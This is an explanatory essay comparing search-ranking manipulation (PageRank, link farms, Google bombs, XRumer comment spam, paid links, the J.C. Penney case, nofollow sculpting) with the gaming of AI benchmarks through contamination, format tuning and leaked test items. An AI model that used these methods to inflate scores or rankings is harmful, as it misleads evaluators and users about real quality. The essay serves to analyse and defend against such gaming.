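# Link spam, PageRank sculpting and the gaming of AI benchmarks: do hidden scoring criteria help?

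## What search rankings and AI benchmarks measure

A search engine tries to list the most useful web pages first. An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers and companies use to compare AI models. A page's usefulness and a model's capability are hard to observe, so search engines and benchmarks rank by a stand-in that is easier to measure, called a signal. Examples are the links that lead to a page and the share of questions a model gets right.

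A high ranking is worth money. Brin and Page's *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine* (1998), which presented Google, noted that people look only at the first few tens of results, however many pages match. In AI, *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, lists attention and investment among the rewards for leading a ranking. Benchmark results can also affect a whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links poor results on a 1987 speech benchmark to a long shortage of AI funding, and a 2012 success on the image benchmark ImageNet to the boom in neural networks.

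Site owners and AI developers try to raise their search rankings and benchmark scores. Some of this work improves the page or the model. The rest is gaming, which raises the ranking or score without a matching improvement in quality.

### PageRank

Search engines that only match the words of a query against the words on a page are easy to mislead, because the page's owner chooses the words. Brin and Page added evidence that the owner controls less easily: links from other people's pages. They adapted the idea from counting academic citations, with two changes. A link from a high-scoring page counts for more, and each page divides its vote equally among all the links on it. The resulting score is PageRank:

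PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × ( PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn) )

Here T1 to Tn are the pages that link to page A, C(T) is the number of links going out of page T, and d is a damping factor between 0 and 1, usually 0.85. The definition is circular because every score depends on other scores, but a computer can still find the scores by starting with equal values, applying the formula to every page, and repeating until the scores stop changing. In 1998 a medium-sized workstation could do this for 26 million pages in a few hours.

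A page's PageRank can also be read as the probability that a random surfer is on that page. At each step, the surfer has a 15% chance of getting bored and jumping to a random page anywhere on the web, and otherwise clicks a random link on the current page. Two details in the 1998 paper do not fit this interpretation. Brin and Page write that the scores sum to one, but with the printed formula they average one (as long as every page links somewhere). Dividing the (1 − d) term by N, the number of pages, fixes this. They also call d the probability of getting bored, but that probability is 1 − d.

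The jump keeps some pages' scores from growing without limit. *PageRank sculpting*, a post Matt Cutts wrote as a Google engineer, describes PageRank as a flow along links. Without the jump, any flow that entered a group of pages linking only to each other would never leave.

Now take a web of three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With d = 0.85 and N = 3, the fixed term is 0.15/3 = 0.05, so:

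- PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(C)
- PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(A)/2
- PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 × ( PR(A)/2 + PR(B) )

If A, B and C each start with a score of one third, their scores are 0.333, 0.192 and 0.475 after the first round and 0.454, 0.192 and 0.355 after the second. They settle at 0.388, 0.215 and 0.397. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores nearly twice as high because C, the highest-scoring page, links only to A, while B gets only half of A's vote.

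PageRank assumes that people link to pages because they find them worth visiting. Someone who makes links to raise a ranking breaks that assumption, and link farms (groups of sites built to link to a target) do so on a large scale. Google never ranked pages by PageRank alone. The 1998 system already used the text of links, and Cutts writes that by 2000 Google's link calculations had gone beyond the published ones.

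### Benchmarks

An AI benchmark has more parts than a search ranking. A test item is one question or task. An answer key gives the correct response, and a scoring rule determines whether the model's output matches the key and how the results for single items combine into one number. A leaderboard is the public table that ranks models by that number. Moritz Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, reduces the method to splitting the data into a training set and a test set, allowing anything on the training set, and ranking the models on the test set. His example of a benchmark that matters to business is MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. Technology executives quote their company's MMLU score to shareholders. Researchers also depend on such scores. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*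 (2025), they justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best previous result.

The scoring rule can decide which model ranks first, even when the models' answers stay the same. Suppose a benchmark has six arithmetic items and four reading items. Model P gets all six arithmetic items and one reading item right, and model Q gets two arithmetic items and all four reading items right. P leads by 70% to 60% if every item counts equally, but Q leads by 66.7% to 62.5% if the two subjects count equally.

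### Why a score goes up

Goodhart's law is better known in the form "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open research, credits that wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* (1997) was about audits of British universities. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives his original wording.

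The law is an adage and does not explain why a particular score rose. The model may really have improved. The developer may have overfitted it, so that it does better on this test than on fresh items of the same kind. The rise may also be due to luck.

Luck is the easiest to quantify. If a model gets a share s of n items right, and the items are a random sample of their kind, the standard error of the score is about √( s(1 − s)/n ). A score of 70% on 100 items has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and two models near that level must differ by about 13 points for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With MMLU's 14,042 items, about one point is enough. Because both models answer the same questions, an item-by-item comparison can often detect smaller gaps. The US standards agency NIST has proposed a statistical model that estimates both the difficulty of each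 item and an AI model's "generalized accuracy", the accuracy to expect on the wider population of questions from which the items come. NIST demonstrated the method on 22 leading models and three common benchmarks, and in many cases it estimated the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and one of them involves luck. If the measured score is true quality plus random noise, the highest scorers are picked partly for noise, and their true quality will on average be lower than their scores suggest. This happens with any imperfect measure, even when nobody is cheating. Gaming belongs to a second mechanism, which they call adversarial, where somebody with different goals acts on the measure. In the third, the link between measure and goal fails at extreme values, and in the fourth, the evaluator's own intervention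 breaks that link.

A benchmark can apparently still rank models correctly after years of competition, even if its scores overstate how good they are. Developers competed on ImageNet for nearly a decade, and Hardt reports that the ranking of its models transferred well to other datasets. Researchers even built a deliberately different dataset called ImageNot, retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and got the same order. The accuracy figures did not carry over. Hardt is less confident about language models because they train on huge crawls of the web, so the evaluator neither knows nor controls what is in a model's training data.

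### Contamination, tuning and saturation

When a model's training data is uncertain, one possible problem is contamination, which means the data contains a benchmark's own items or answers. The model can then recall an answer without working it out. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of the ten recent ones.

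In benchmark-specific tuning, or benchmaxxing, a developer trains a model towards a benchmark's style, format or grader, which doesn't require leaked test items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied the effect of this sort of preparation on 53 language models, using MMLU and GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematics problems. For the same amount of training computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. The lead vanished after the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar questions.

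To check this explanation, the researchers recreated the gap by giving a random half of the older models the extra training. That half led the rest by 9 and 19 points. Another experiment makes memorised items an unlikely cause. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer and older models were level when the test measured which answer text a model assigned the highest probability. When the researchers rewrote the same items as multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably got better at the multiple-choice format.

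Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task is not malpractice, and answering multiple-choice questions properly is a real, if narrow, skill. But the score misleads readers who take it as a measure of general knowledge. Tuning is also hard to classify as either improvement or overfitting. A tuned model will do well on new questions in the same format, so new questions alone will not reveal the tuning, but a different test of the same ability might.

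A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires that the top models be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the top scores bunch together. By this measure, 29 of 60 language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

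That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues treat benchmark size. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of items with its square root, which makes the standard errors much larger. Suppose the best model scores 92% on 1,000 items and the fifth scores 90%. The index is 0.93 with the square root, "very high" on their scale, but 0.09, or "low", with the full 1,000 items. In their own check, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category after this switch, though the order from most to least saturated hardly changed. The order therefore seems more reliable than the figure of 29.

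A benchmark can be saturated without being overfitted. The models may have mastered the task, or there may be too few items to detect the differences that remain. Faulty grading can also keep every model below 100%. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, included tests that rejected working solutions. A developer can also overfit to a hard benchmark on which the scores are still far apart. One of the best-known results from Akhtar and colleagues' study is that saturation did not differ meaningfully between 56 public benchmarks and 4 private ones. This is limited evidence about whether secrecy prevents overfitting, because four is a very small group and models can improve without any gaming, even on a benchmark kept completely secret.

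### What can be hidden, and from whom

Secrecy is the obvious defence against both contamination and tuning, but the word covers several arrangements.

| What is hidden | From the model during the test | From the developer | From the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Impossible: the model must read a question to answer it | Possible before the test; afterwards only if the evaluator runs the model on its own machines | Possible |
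| Answers | Normal practice, though a model with web access may find leaked ones | Possible even after the items are known, but staff can work many answers out | Possible |
| Scoring rule and weights | Possible: the prompt need not mention them | Possible, though repeated scores give clues | Possible, at some cost in trust |
| Choice of tasks | Partly: the model sees the task in front of it | Possible until the test begins | Possible, at some cost in trust |

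Real benchmarks sit at very different points in this table. Stanford's HELM publishes its prompts, the models' outputs and the scoring. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards name broad task categories but keep the data and scoring thresholds private. NIST has long tested face-recognition software on images that vendors never see, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports a newer programme that tests image and text models in much the same way.

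The first two columns are easy to confuse. Hiding a scoring rule from the model means leaving it out of the prompt, which affects only that run. The developer may have read the rule months earlier and trained the model to satisfy it. Hiding the rule from the developer prevents this, but is much harder to keep up. Commercial models usually run on the developer's own servers, so the developer receives every question an evaluator sends and could log it. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) takes the strict position that test data has leaked as soon as anyone sends it to a model. By that standard, data counts as leaked even if the developer never kept or used it, but outsiders usually have no way to check whether it did.

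### Where search and benchmarks differ

Search engines have powers that most benchmark authors lack. Google keeps its own copy of the pages it crawls, can see the links it counts, and can change the formula for every site at once without asking anyone. It also ranks continuously, so a page that loses its place loses its visitors. Most benchmark authors own only the test. They cannot inspect a model's training data, and a score from one day's run can stay in a company's publicity long after the items have leaked. (Chatbot Arena, which ranks models on prompts that its users keep supplying, is closer to a search engine in this respect.)

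Search rankings and AI benchmarks also differ in how they can be gamed. A site owner who studies a ranking rule must still obtain links, and these have to sit on the open web where the search engine can find them. A model can memorise the test itself, and the evidence stays in training data that only the developer holds.

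## How link schemes raised PageRank

Site owners who want more links than others will freely give can swap links, create their own, plant them on other people's sites or buy them. In *Web Spam Taxonomy*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2004) wrote that web spam, including link spam, had recently increased dramatically and was making search results worse.

### Link exchanges and link farms

In a link exchange, two site owners agree to each add one link to the other's site. This works because PageRank counts a traded link like any other. In a link farm, one person makes all the pages that link to the target, so they don't need a partner.

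In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) calculated how much a link farm can raise the PageRank of a target page. In the simplest farm, k pages each link only to the target, which links back to all of them. Let N be the number of pages on the web, c the damping factor (Brin and Page's d), and λ the total PageRank, before damping, that the target receives from any outside pages that link to it. Scores sum to one, so the average page has a PageRank of 1/N.

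If t is the target's score and b is the score of each farm page, then:

- b = (1 − c)/N + c × t/k
- t = (1 − c)/N + cλ + c × k × b

Substituting the first equation into the second gives t = cλ + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N + c²t. Moving c²t to the left and dividing by 1 − c², which equals (1 − c)(1 + c), gives the target's score:

t = cλ/(1 − c²) + (ck + 1)/((1 + c)N)

This agrees with Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's theorem. The first term comes from outside links. Without a farm, these would give the target cλ, so the farm multiplies their effect by 1/(1 − c²), which is about 3.6 at c = 0.85. If λ instead stands for the PageRank that arrives after damping, the first term is λ/(1 − c²). Relative to the PageRank sent before damping, the factor is about 3.1. The second term comes from the farm itself. With 1,000 farm pages it is 851/(1.85N), or about 460/N, so a page with no links from outside the farm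 can score about 460 times the average.

The attack works because the formula gives every page a minimum score, and pages are nearly free to make. The minimum, which comes from the random surfer's jumps, is (1 − c)/N, or 0.15/N. A thousand worthless pages therefore have a total of 150/N and pass 85% of it to the target, which brings the target to about 128/N including its own minimum. The target links back to the farm, so the PageRank that leaves it returns, reduced by damping at each step. These repeated trips multiply the 128/N by 3.6.

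Changing the damping factor would hardly help. The same farm still gives its target 334/N at c = 0.5, where the minimum score is higher and the loop is weaker, and 488/N at c = 0.95. The search engine could instead withhold the minimum score from pages it has no reason to trust, which is roughly the idea behind TrustRank, a later defence. If neither the farm nor its target received the minimum score, only the outside links would count.

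Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher PageRank. To reach this maximum, the farm pages must link only to the target, all links from outside the farm must go to the target, and the target must link to one or more farm pages and nothing else.

Two farm owners can do better by trading links. Each owner removes the links from their target page to their farm pages and links the target only to the other owner's target. If each owner has 1,000 farm pages, the PageRank of each target rises from 460/N to 851/N, because PageRank that used to flow back to the farm pages now circulates between the targets. The owners then need another way to get the farm pages into the search engine's index, such as registering a separate domain for each one.

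In larger link exchanges, some target pages can lose PageRank. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculated the scores for ten farms of 1,000 to 10,000 pages. When the ten target pages linked to each other in a ring, the largest farm's target scored less than it would have alone. When every target linked to every other, all ten gained, and the smallest farm's target gained most.

Running a real farm takes domain registrations, hosting, hardware and time. A farm with the ideal structure is easy to recognise, so a careful spammer adds irregular links and accepts a somewhat lower score. How well farms worked in practice is less clear than the algebra. Byrne (2004) called them highly ineffective because Google already ignored certain kinds of manipulative links. But Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina wrote a year later that large numbers of spammers were using every technique in their paper. Their detection method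 flagged 25,000 sites in a 2003 index of the search engine AltaVista, and about 95% of these were the targets of very large farms. That shows farms were common, but not how many succeeded.

### Google bombs

A Google bomb makes a page rank for a phrase by using that phrase as the text of links to the page. Google treats the clickable text of a link as a description of the page it leads to, so a page can rank for words that appear nowhere on it. In April 2001 the blogger Adam Mathes asked readers to link to a friend's website with the words "talentless hack". According to Byrne, the site was the first result for that phrase within days and stayed there for at least eleven months.

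The best-known Google bomb attached the phrase "miserable failure" to President George W. Bush's official biography. *Engineering Google Results to Make a Political Point* (2004), a New York Times article, credits the campaign to George Johnston, a computer programmer with a political blog, and reports that the biography reached first place in about six weeks. Search Engine Watch put the number of links at a few hundred at most. *Deconstructing Google bombs* (Tatum, 2005) found links to the biography on about 1,000 domains. About 43% were government sites and another 43% were blogs or personal pages, most of which had joined the campaign, so its count fits Search Engine Watch's estimate.

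A bomb took little more than persuading other people to join in. According to the Times article, as few as 20 links may have been enough for some bombs, and the popularity of the linking sites mattered more than their number. The search phrase also had to be obscure. Craig Silverstein, then Google's director of technology, told the Times that he didn't think the trick could work on a query such as "IBM", which has well-defined results. In July 2005 Tatum assigned a Google bomb as coursework, and a class of undergraduates got their chosen website to first place for "issues that matter".

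Google bombs could also improve search results. In 2004 a search for "Jew" returned an antisemitic website first, and bloggers displaced it in about a month by linking the word to its Wikipedia article. Tatum found that 87% of the links to that article came from blogs. The bloggers used the same technique as the pranksters, and the ranking formula treated links the same way regardless of motive.

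In January 2007 Google changed its algorithm so that most Googlebombed searches returned articles about the Googlebomb instead of its target. Moulton and Carattini (2007), in *A quick word about Googlebombs*, counted fewer than a hundred well-known cases and gave public relations as the main reason for acting, because people had begun to think the results were Google's own opinion. In *Algorithm to reduce Googlebomb impact*, Cutts told a commenter that the change applied only when people pushed somebody else's site up for a phrase. It did not affect sites that wanted to rank for the phrase themselves, which he considered ordinary search engine optimisation, so it did nothing about companies that arranged well-worded links to their own pages.

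### Comment spam

Blogs, forums and guestbooks let strangers post links on other people's pages. Comment spammers used these links to pass some of those pages' PageRank to their own sites. Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) gives the example of a blog comment that reads "Visit my discount pharmaceuticals site". In the farm formula, these links add to λ.

One such link usually adds very little to a page's score. Suppose a forum thread has twice the average score, 2/N, and 100 links. Each link sends 0.02/N, while a farm page has at least 0.15/N to send, so it takes seven or eight comments to match one farm page. Spammers therefore needed many links, and they used software to post them. The Register's *VXers publish blog poisoning tool* (July 2007) reported that XRumer, a program that automatically posted links on forums and blogs, was on sale for around $450.

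Shin, Gupta and Myers, in *The Nuts and Bolts of a Forum Spam Automator*, studied the forum spam program XRumer by reading its documentation and running a demonstration version against their own forum. A companion program searched Google and other engines for forums on a suitable topic. XRumer then registered accounts, creating Gmail addresses for them if necessary, and posted the message in many different wordings to get past filters. It could post a question from one account and answer it from another, so that the link looked like a helpful reply. Even if the forum's owner deleted the comment, the spammer could still gain a link, because some websites published statistics on where their visitors came from. XRumer could make its visits appear to come from the spammer's site, which put a link to that site on the statistics page.

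Many forums used CAPTCHAs, puzzles that are meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. XRumer solved the weaker ones itself and could send the rest to services that charged about $1 per 1,000 puzzles. At that price, solving one puzzle for each of 100,000 comments would cost about $100. Forum owners then had to find and delete the spam. A search engine couldn't simply drop the affected forums, because many of them were useful.

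From January 2005, websites could add the nofollow tag to visitors' links so that Google would give them no credit, but the spam continued. Search Engine Roundtable judged the tag ineffective in *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry*. One likely reason is that a comment can also bring visitors directly, as Shin and colleagues point out. Another is that when a comment costs a fraction of a cent, checking which sites use the tag is hardly worth a spammer's time.

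### Paid links

A link buyer pays for a link from a site that has earned its PageRank honestly. The formula shows why this can be a good deal. Suppose a well-known site's front page scores 10,000 times the average and has 50 links. Each link sends 200/N, as much as the combined minimum scores of about 1,300 farm pages, and the buyer doesn't have to build or maintain anything. The site's owner can add a link in a minute and may not care that it slightly dilutes the page's other links.

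Google objects to paid links that pass ranking credit, but allows them if they carry a nofollow or "sponsored" tag. Google's *A reminder about selling links that pass PageRank* (2013) warned site owners about offers to pay for links or "advertorials" (advertisements written as articles), and said that sellers risked losing trust in search results. This rule is hard to enforce because search engines usually can't detect the payment.

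Buyers could also hire people to raise their search rankings. Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues, in *Dirty Jobs*, analysed more than seven years of data from the job site Freelancer.com and found a labour market for abusing web services, including this kind of work. BuzzFeed News found online marketplaces that placed customers' links on hacked websites, including those of charities, churches and journalists. The links quickly raised the customers' rankings.

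### J.C. Penney, 2011

The American department store chain J.C. Penney ranked at or near the top of Google for months, including the 2010 Christmas season, for searches such as "dresses", "bedding", "area rugs" and "skinny jeans". For "Samsonite carry on luggage" it ranked above Samsonite itself. The New York Times thought this was odd, asked Doug Pierce, a search specialist, to investigate, and published the results in David Segal's *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search* in February 2011.

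Using a public tool that lists the links to a site, Pierce found 2,015 pages where phrases such as "evening dresses" or "little black dress" linked directly to Penney's page for dresses. Most of the pages had nothing to do with clothes. One was on a nuclear engineering site and another on a casino site. Search Engine Land's *New York Times Exposes J.C. Penney Link Scheme That Causes Plummeting Rankings* noted that many of the linking sites seemed to contain nothing but links. The scheme combined paid links with the descriptive wording of a Google bomb, and some of the sites resembled a link farm.

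It is less certain who ordered the links. Weintraub (2011) wrote in *J.C. Penney gets busted juicing its Google results* that the company had bought and traded them, apparently through an outside search firm. Penney told the Times that it had not authorised or known about the links, and it dismissed the firm.

The Times sent its evidence to Google. Cutts, who ran Google's team for fighting web spam, confirmed that the links broke the rules, and on the evening of February 9 Google demoted Penney by hand. Between 7 p.m. and 9 p.m., Penney fell from first to 71st for "Samsonite carry on luggage" and from first to 68th for "living room furniture". Its average position for 59 search terms fell from 1.3 on February 1 to 52 by February 10.

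These falls probably overstate what the links were worth, because Google was punishing the site as well as ignoring the links. Penney was a large retailer with many legitimate links, and it would probably have ranked well above 52nd without the scheme. Its average rank had already slipped to 4 by February 8, after a change to Google's algorithm and before the manual penalty. That earlier drop may be closer to the links' contribution, though nobody outside Google could say how much of it was due to them.

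According to the Times, Google had already caught violations involving Penney's site three times, most recently in November 2010, and had not checked afterwards whether they had stopped. An outsider then found the links with a public tool.

### Link buying in 2025 and 2026

People still buy links, although Google's spam policies forbid it. As of November 2026, the ban covers payment in money, goods or services, including free products given on condition that the recipient writes about them and includes a link. The policies also ban excessive link exchanges, automated link building and forum comments with keyword-rich links.

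Google's usual response to link spam has become less visible than the one Penney got. Google's *December 2022 link spam update* (2022) described improvements to SpamBrain, an AI system that cancels the effect of unnatural links. A site that relied on bought links may drop in the rankings when they stop counting, or the buyer may only have wasted the money. Public reports of paid links rarely have a direct effect. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Why Google Seems To Not Penalize Sites After Paid Backlink Reports*, Google's Gary Illyes explains that the company uses the reports to improve its algorithms and does not act on each one. These improvements can take months.

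Google's rules and its own account of how it enforces them don't show how many bought links still work. A market for links still exists, but this is weak evidence that some do, since a buyer whose ranking rises can't easily tell whether the links caused it.

Some buyers now pay for a site's reputation without buying a link. Some take over an expired domain and use it for unrelated pages, such as casino pages on a primary school's former website. Others pay a respected site to host their pages, which then benefit from its reputation. Google may manually demote these hosted pages outside the European Economic Area, while within the area it may instead rank them separately from the rest of the site.

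AI-written answers have given spammers another target. In May 2026, Google made explicit that its spam policies also apply to the AI responses in its search results (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026). These responses can draw on comments about a product in blogs, videos and forum discussions, and PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* describes Google's warning against seeking "inauthentic mentions" there. Such a mention could influence an answer without containing a link.

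## PageRank sculpting and the secrecy of ranking rules

Google publishes its rules against spam but keeps most of its ranking formula secret. Secrecy should make gaming harder, because site owners can't easily raise a score when they don't know how Google calculates it. This is difficult for outsiders to test, because they rarely learn when the formula changed. One exception is a change in how Google treats nofollow links, which it made by mid-2008 and revealed in June 2009.

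### From comment spam to sculpting

Google introduced the nofollow tag in January 2005 to remove the reward for comment spam by giving tagged links no credit. Blog software could tag visitors' links automatically, so most bloggers didn't need to do anything. The makers of LiveJournal, WordPress and other blogging programs signed up before the announcement, and the rival search engines Yahoo and MSN Search supported the tag. Google explained that the tag was not a vote against the site where the comment appeared.

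The day before the announcement, Willison's *rel="nofollow"* (2005) passed on a prediction that spammers would carry on regardless, hoping to find an undefended site. The prediction held even on Google's own blog for site owners. Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn't save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam* quotes Google's complaint that most comments there were off-topic or spam.

Google soon recommended nofollow for paid links too. Site owners also began adding it to some of the links between their own pages so that more PageRank would flow through the rest, a practice called PageRank sculpting. Some site owners were already steering PageRank before nofollow existed. *Nofollow & PageRank Manipulation* (Chris, 2009), a web publisher's blog post, describes years of editing menus to direct PageRank to chosen pages. Nofollow made this easier, because an owner could keep a link for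 visitors and still stop it from passing PageRank. Netconcepts' *Sculpting your PageRank for Maxiumum SEO Impact* suggested tagging links to eleven kinds of "low-value" page, including the shopping cart, the privacy policy, the FAQ and the customer help centre.

Google helped make sculpting popular. According to Search Engine Land's *Google Loses “Backwards Compatibility” On Paid Link Blocking & PageRank Sculpting*, it caught on in mid-2007 after Google's Matt Cutts told a group of search consultants that YouTube was doing it. Cutts also praised the travel site Expedia for adding nofollow to its "Sign in" link, asking "why waste that PageRank" on a page that would not benefit users. Search Engine Roundtable reported him saying that there was "no stigma" in using nofollow on internal links. Each time, he added that most site owners didn't need to bother.

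Whether sculpting counts as gaming is therefore debatable. It raised the PageRank of favoured pages without improving them, but the people who did it were following the search engine's own advice.

### Ten points and ten links

Cutts explained the change with a page that has ten points of PageRank and ten links, five of them nofollowed. Under the old rule, Google left the nofollowed links out when it divided the points, so each of the other five links passed two points. Under the new rule, Google divides the points by all ten links. The five ordinary links pass one point each, and the other five points are lost. (Damping reduces all of these figures by the same proportion.)

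If a page has P points and n links, m of them nofollowed, each ordinary link passes P/(n − m) under the old rule and P/n under the new one. Sculpting used to multiply the value of each remaining link by n/(n − m). Nofollowing half the links doubled that value, while nofollowing one in ten raised it by only 11%.

Search Engine Land's *PageRank Sculpting Is Dead! Long Live PageRank Sculpting!* reassured site owners that they had lost a bonus and were not being penalised. This is too optimistic under the classic PageRank formula. Take a site whose home page links to ten inner pages, each of which links only back to the home page. Suppose that damping is 0.85, as before, and that links from other sites add 100/N to the home page's score, where 1/N is the score of an average page. The owner wants to promote five of the inner pages and tags the links to the other five.

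| Scores, as multiples of the average page's | Home page | Each promoted page | Each of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nofollow | 365 | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| Five links nofollowed, old rule | 365 | 62.3 | 0.15 |
| Five links nofollowed, new rule | 159 | 13.6 | 0.15 |

Sculpting doubles the promoted pages' scores under the old rule, but under the new rule it cuts them by more than half, from 31.2 to 13.6. They fall because the PageRank that used to flow to the other five pages, return to the home page and circulate again now disappears. Tagging even one link lowers the nine remaining pages from 31.2 to 24.8, whereas the old rule would have raised them to 34.7.

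Real sites would lose less than this, because their pages have several links to each other and some links to other sites. Google's real formula is also more complicated. But under the new rule, a site loses PageRank whenever it tags pages that would have sent PageRank back into the site.

The change also affected blogs that used nofollow for its original purpose, on links in comments, by reducing the PageRank they passed through their own links. A blog page with ten links of its own and 90 nofollowed links from commenters used to pass a tenth of its PageRank through each of its own links, and now passes a hundredth. Cutts answered this objection by saying that comments had diluted PageRank in the same way before 2005. He advised bloggers not to close their comments, and said that parts of Google's system encourage links to good sites.

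### A change that nobody noticed

Cutts revealed the new rule at SMX Advanced, a search marketing conference, in early June 2009. About two weeks later he wrote on his blog that Google had made the change more than a year before. Search Engine Land dated the change to May 2008 or earlier, and a consultant who commented on SEO Book's *Expert SEO Testing* suspected it happened in late 2007.

Google had expected site owners, or people running tests, to notice that sculpting had stopped working, but they didn't. Search Engine Land counted at least four conferences that discussed sculpting after the change. Consultants kept recommending it, and some reported large gains. SEO Book pointed out that consultants who had reported obvious benefits from sculpting never reported a drop when it stopped working.

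This makes the change a natural experiment, though without a control group. The benefit disappeared on a date site owners didn't know, so their expectations stayed the same while the real effect changed. If their tests had measured that effect, the results should have changed too.

The tests were probably too crude, because a site's ranking depends on many things that change at once, and a consultant with a few sites can't isolate one of them. The consultant who suspected that the change came in late 2007 also wrote that even radical sculpting had moved only a little PageRank, and that an extra 5–10% for pages three levels down would have been a lot. He noted that sites with internal nofollow tags still seemed to do better after the change. Whoever added those tags was working on the site's search ranking and probably improving other things as well. SEO Book suggested that some consultants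 had mistaken the effect of their own publicity for the effect of sculpting.

There are other explanations for the silence. SEO Book says a few operators with many sites can test Google's formula properly but prefer to keep their findings private. Some site owners suspected that Google had changed nothing and was only trying to talk them out of a technique that worked, and no public data rules this out.

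It seems most likely that nobody noticed Google withdrawing the reward because the effect was small and hard to detect, so the case is limited evidence about larger changes. Site owners would be much more likely to notice if links from other sites stopped counting. But Cutts wrote that Google had made other, larger changes to its treatment of links and that people had missed those too.

### What the secrecy achieved

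The secret change removed the benefit of sculpting but did not stop the practice. Site owners decide whether to sculpt based on the benefit they expect, and an unannounced change does not alter that expectation. They kept paying for work that, in the model above, lowered their own scores.

The change succeeded if Google only wanted to protect its rankings, since promoted pages lost their artificial advantage whether or not their owners knew about it. But Cutts said Google made the change because its staff had noticed that some sites, in trying to redirect their PageRank, were cutting off sections with high-quality information, such as user forums.

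One reader of his post pointed out that passing less PageRank to the untagged pages does nothing for the forums, because the links to them still carry the tag. Another wrote that if Google wanted owners to remove their tags, it should have announced the change immediately. Both objections to Cutts's explanation seem right. An evaluator can correct scores with a secret rule, but usually has to tell people about the rule to change what they do. Cutts introduced his reason with "for one thing", so there may have been others. The consultant on SEO Book guessed that Google wanted to save computing time.

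The delay also lost Google some trust. Search Engine Roundtable's *NoFollow To Cause Revolt* (2009) complained that Cutts had answered a question about sculpting in a video only days before the conference without mentioning the change. In the video he advised against using nofollow for sculpting, but didn't say that it no longer worked. aimClear's *The Only Google-Thing Evaporating is Our Trust*, a post by a search marketing agency, accused Google of giving out misleading information. Its author objected that consultants had rebuilt sites as Google advised and now apparently had to test Google's advice before relying on it, but didn't much mind losing nofollow as a tool.

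The secrecy would have been easier to defend if Google had never recommended sculpting. An evaluator that quietly changes a published rule not only withholds information but also misleads people who still rely on the old rule.

### Sculpting after 2009

The announcement persuaded only some site owners to stop sculpting. In an August 2009 poll by Search Engine Roundtable, 38% of respondents said they would keep the nofollow tags on their links. Keeping the tags doesn't prove that an owner was still sculpting, because the owner may have had another reason or thought removing them was too much work.

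Others looked for new methods. Cutts had confirmed that each link on a page still reduces the share of the others, so an owner could gain by having fewer links that Google counts, for example by removing some. Six months after the announcement, Search Engine Land's *PageRank Sculpting Leaves NoFollowed Tags Behind* described a page with 70 points and 35 links, each passing two points. Removing the less useful links more than tripled what the important pages received. Google had no objection. Cutts called choosing what to link to from the home page a better form of sculpting, and removing links can also make a site easier to use.

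The other way is to hide links from Google but not from visitors. Perishable Press described loading the links from a separate JavaScript file, which Google could not read at the time, or putting them in an iframe, which displays one page inside another. Later, some owners replaced links with form buttons. Search Engine Journal's *Google Confirms a Way to Hide Internal Links* reports that Google's John Mueller confirmed its crawler does not click such buttons. Hidden links were still in use in February 2026, when guarriman3 asked other site owners, in *JS-obfuscated links for link sculpting. Does Google crawl them?*, whether Google could decode the scrambled addresses on a site with thousands of pages.

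Outsiders still know little about how nofollowed links affect the flow of PageRank, and Google's answers have not always helped. In 2015 someone asked Andrey Lipattsev, a search strategist at Google, how much PageRank each ordinary link passes on a page with two ordinary links and one nofollowed link. Under the 2009 rule, the answer is a third. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Have Changed How PageRank Flows With Nofollow Links* (2015) reports that Lipattsev answered a half, the figure under the old rule, and later said that it was either a half or a third and depended on many other factors. Two days after the report, Mueller said in an online video session that Search Engine Roundtable had taken the remark out of context. He advised site owners to ignore the question and did not say which figure was right.

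In 2019 Mueller called internal sculpting with nofollow a waste of time. In March 2023, almost 14 years after Cutts announced that nofollow doesn't let a site hoard PageRank, Mueller was still correcting the belief that it does, which Search Engine Roundtable reported as a "common SEO myth". Evidently people are slow to learn of clear statements too, especially when many older guides contradict them.

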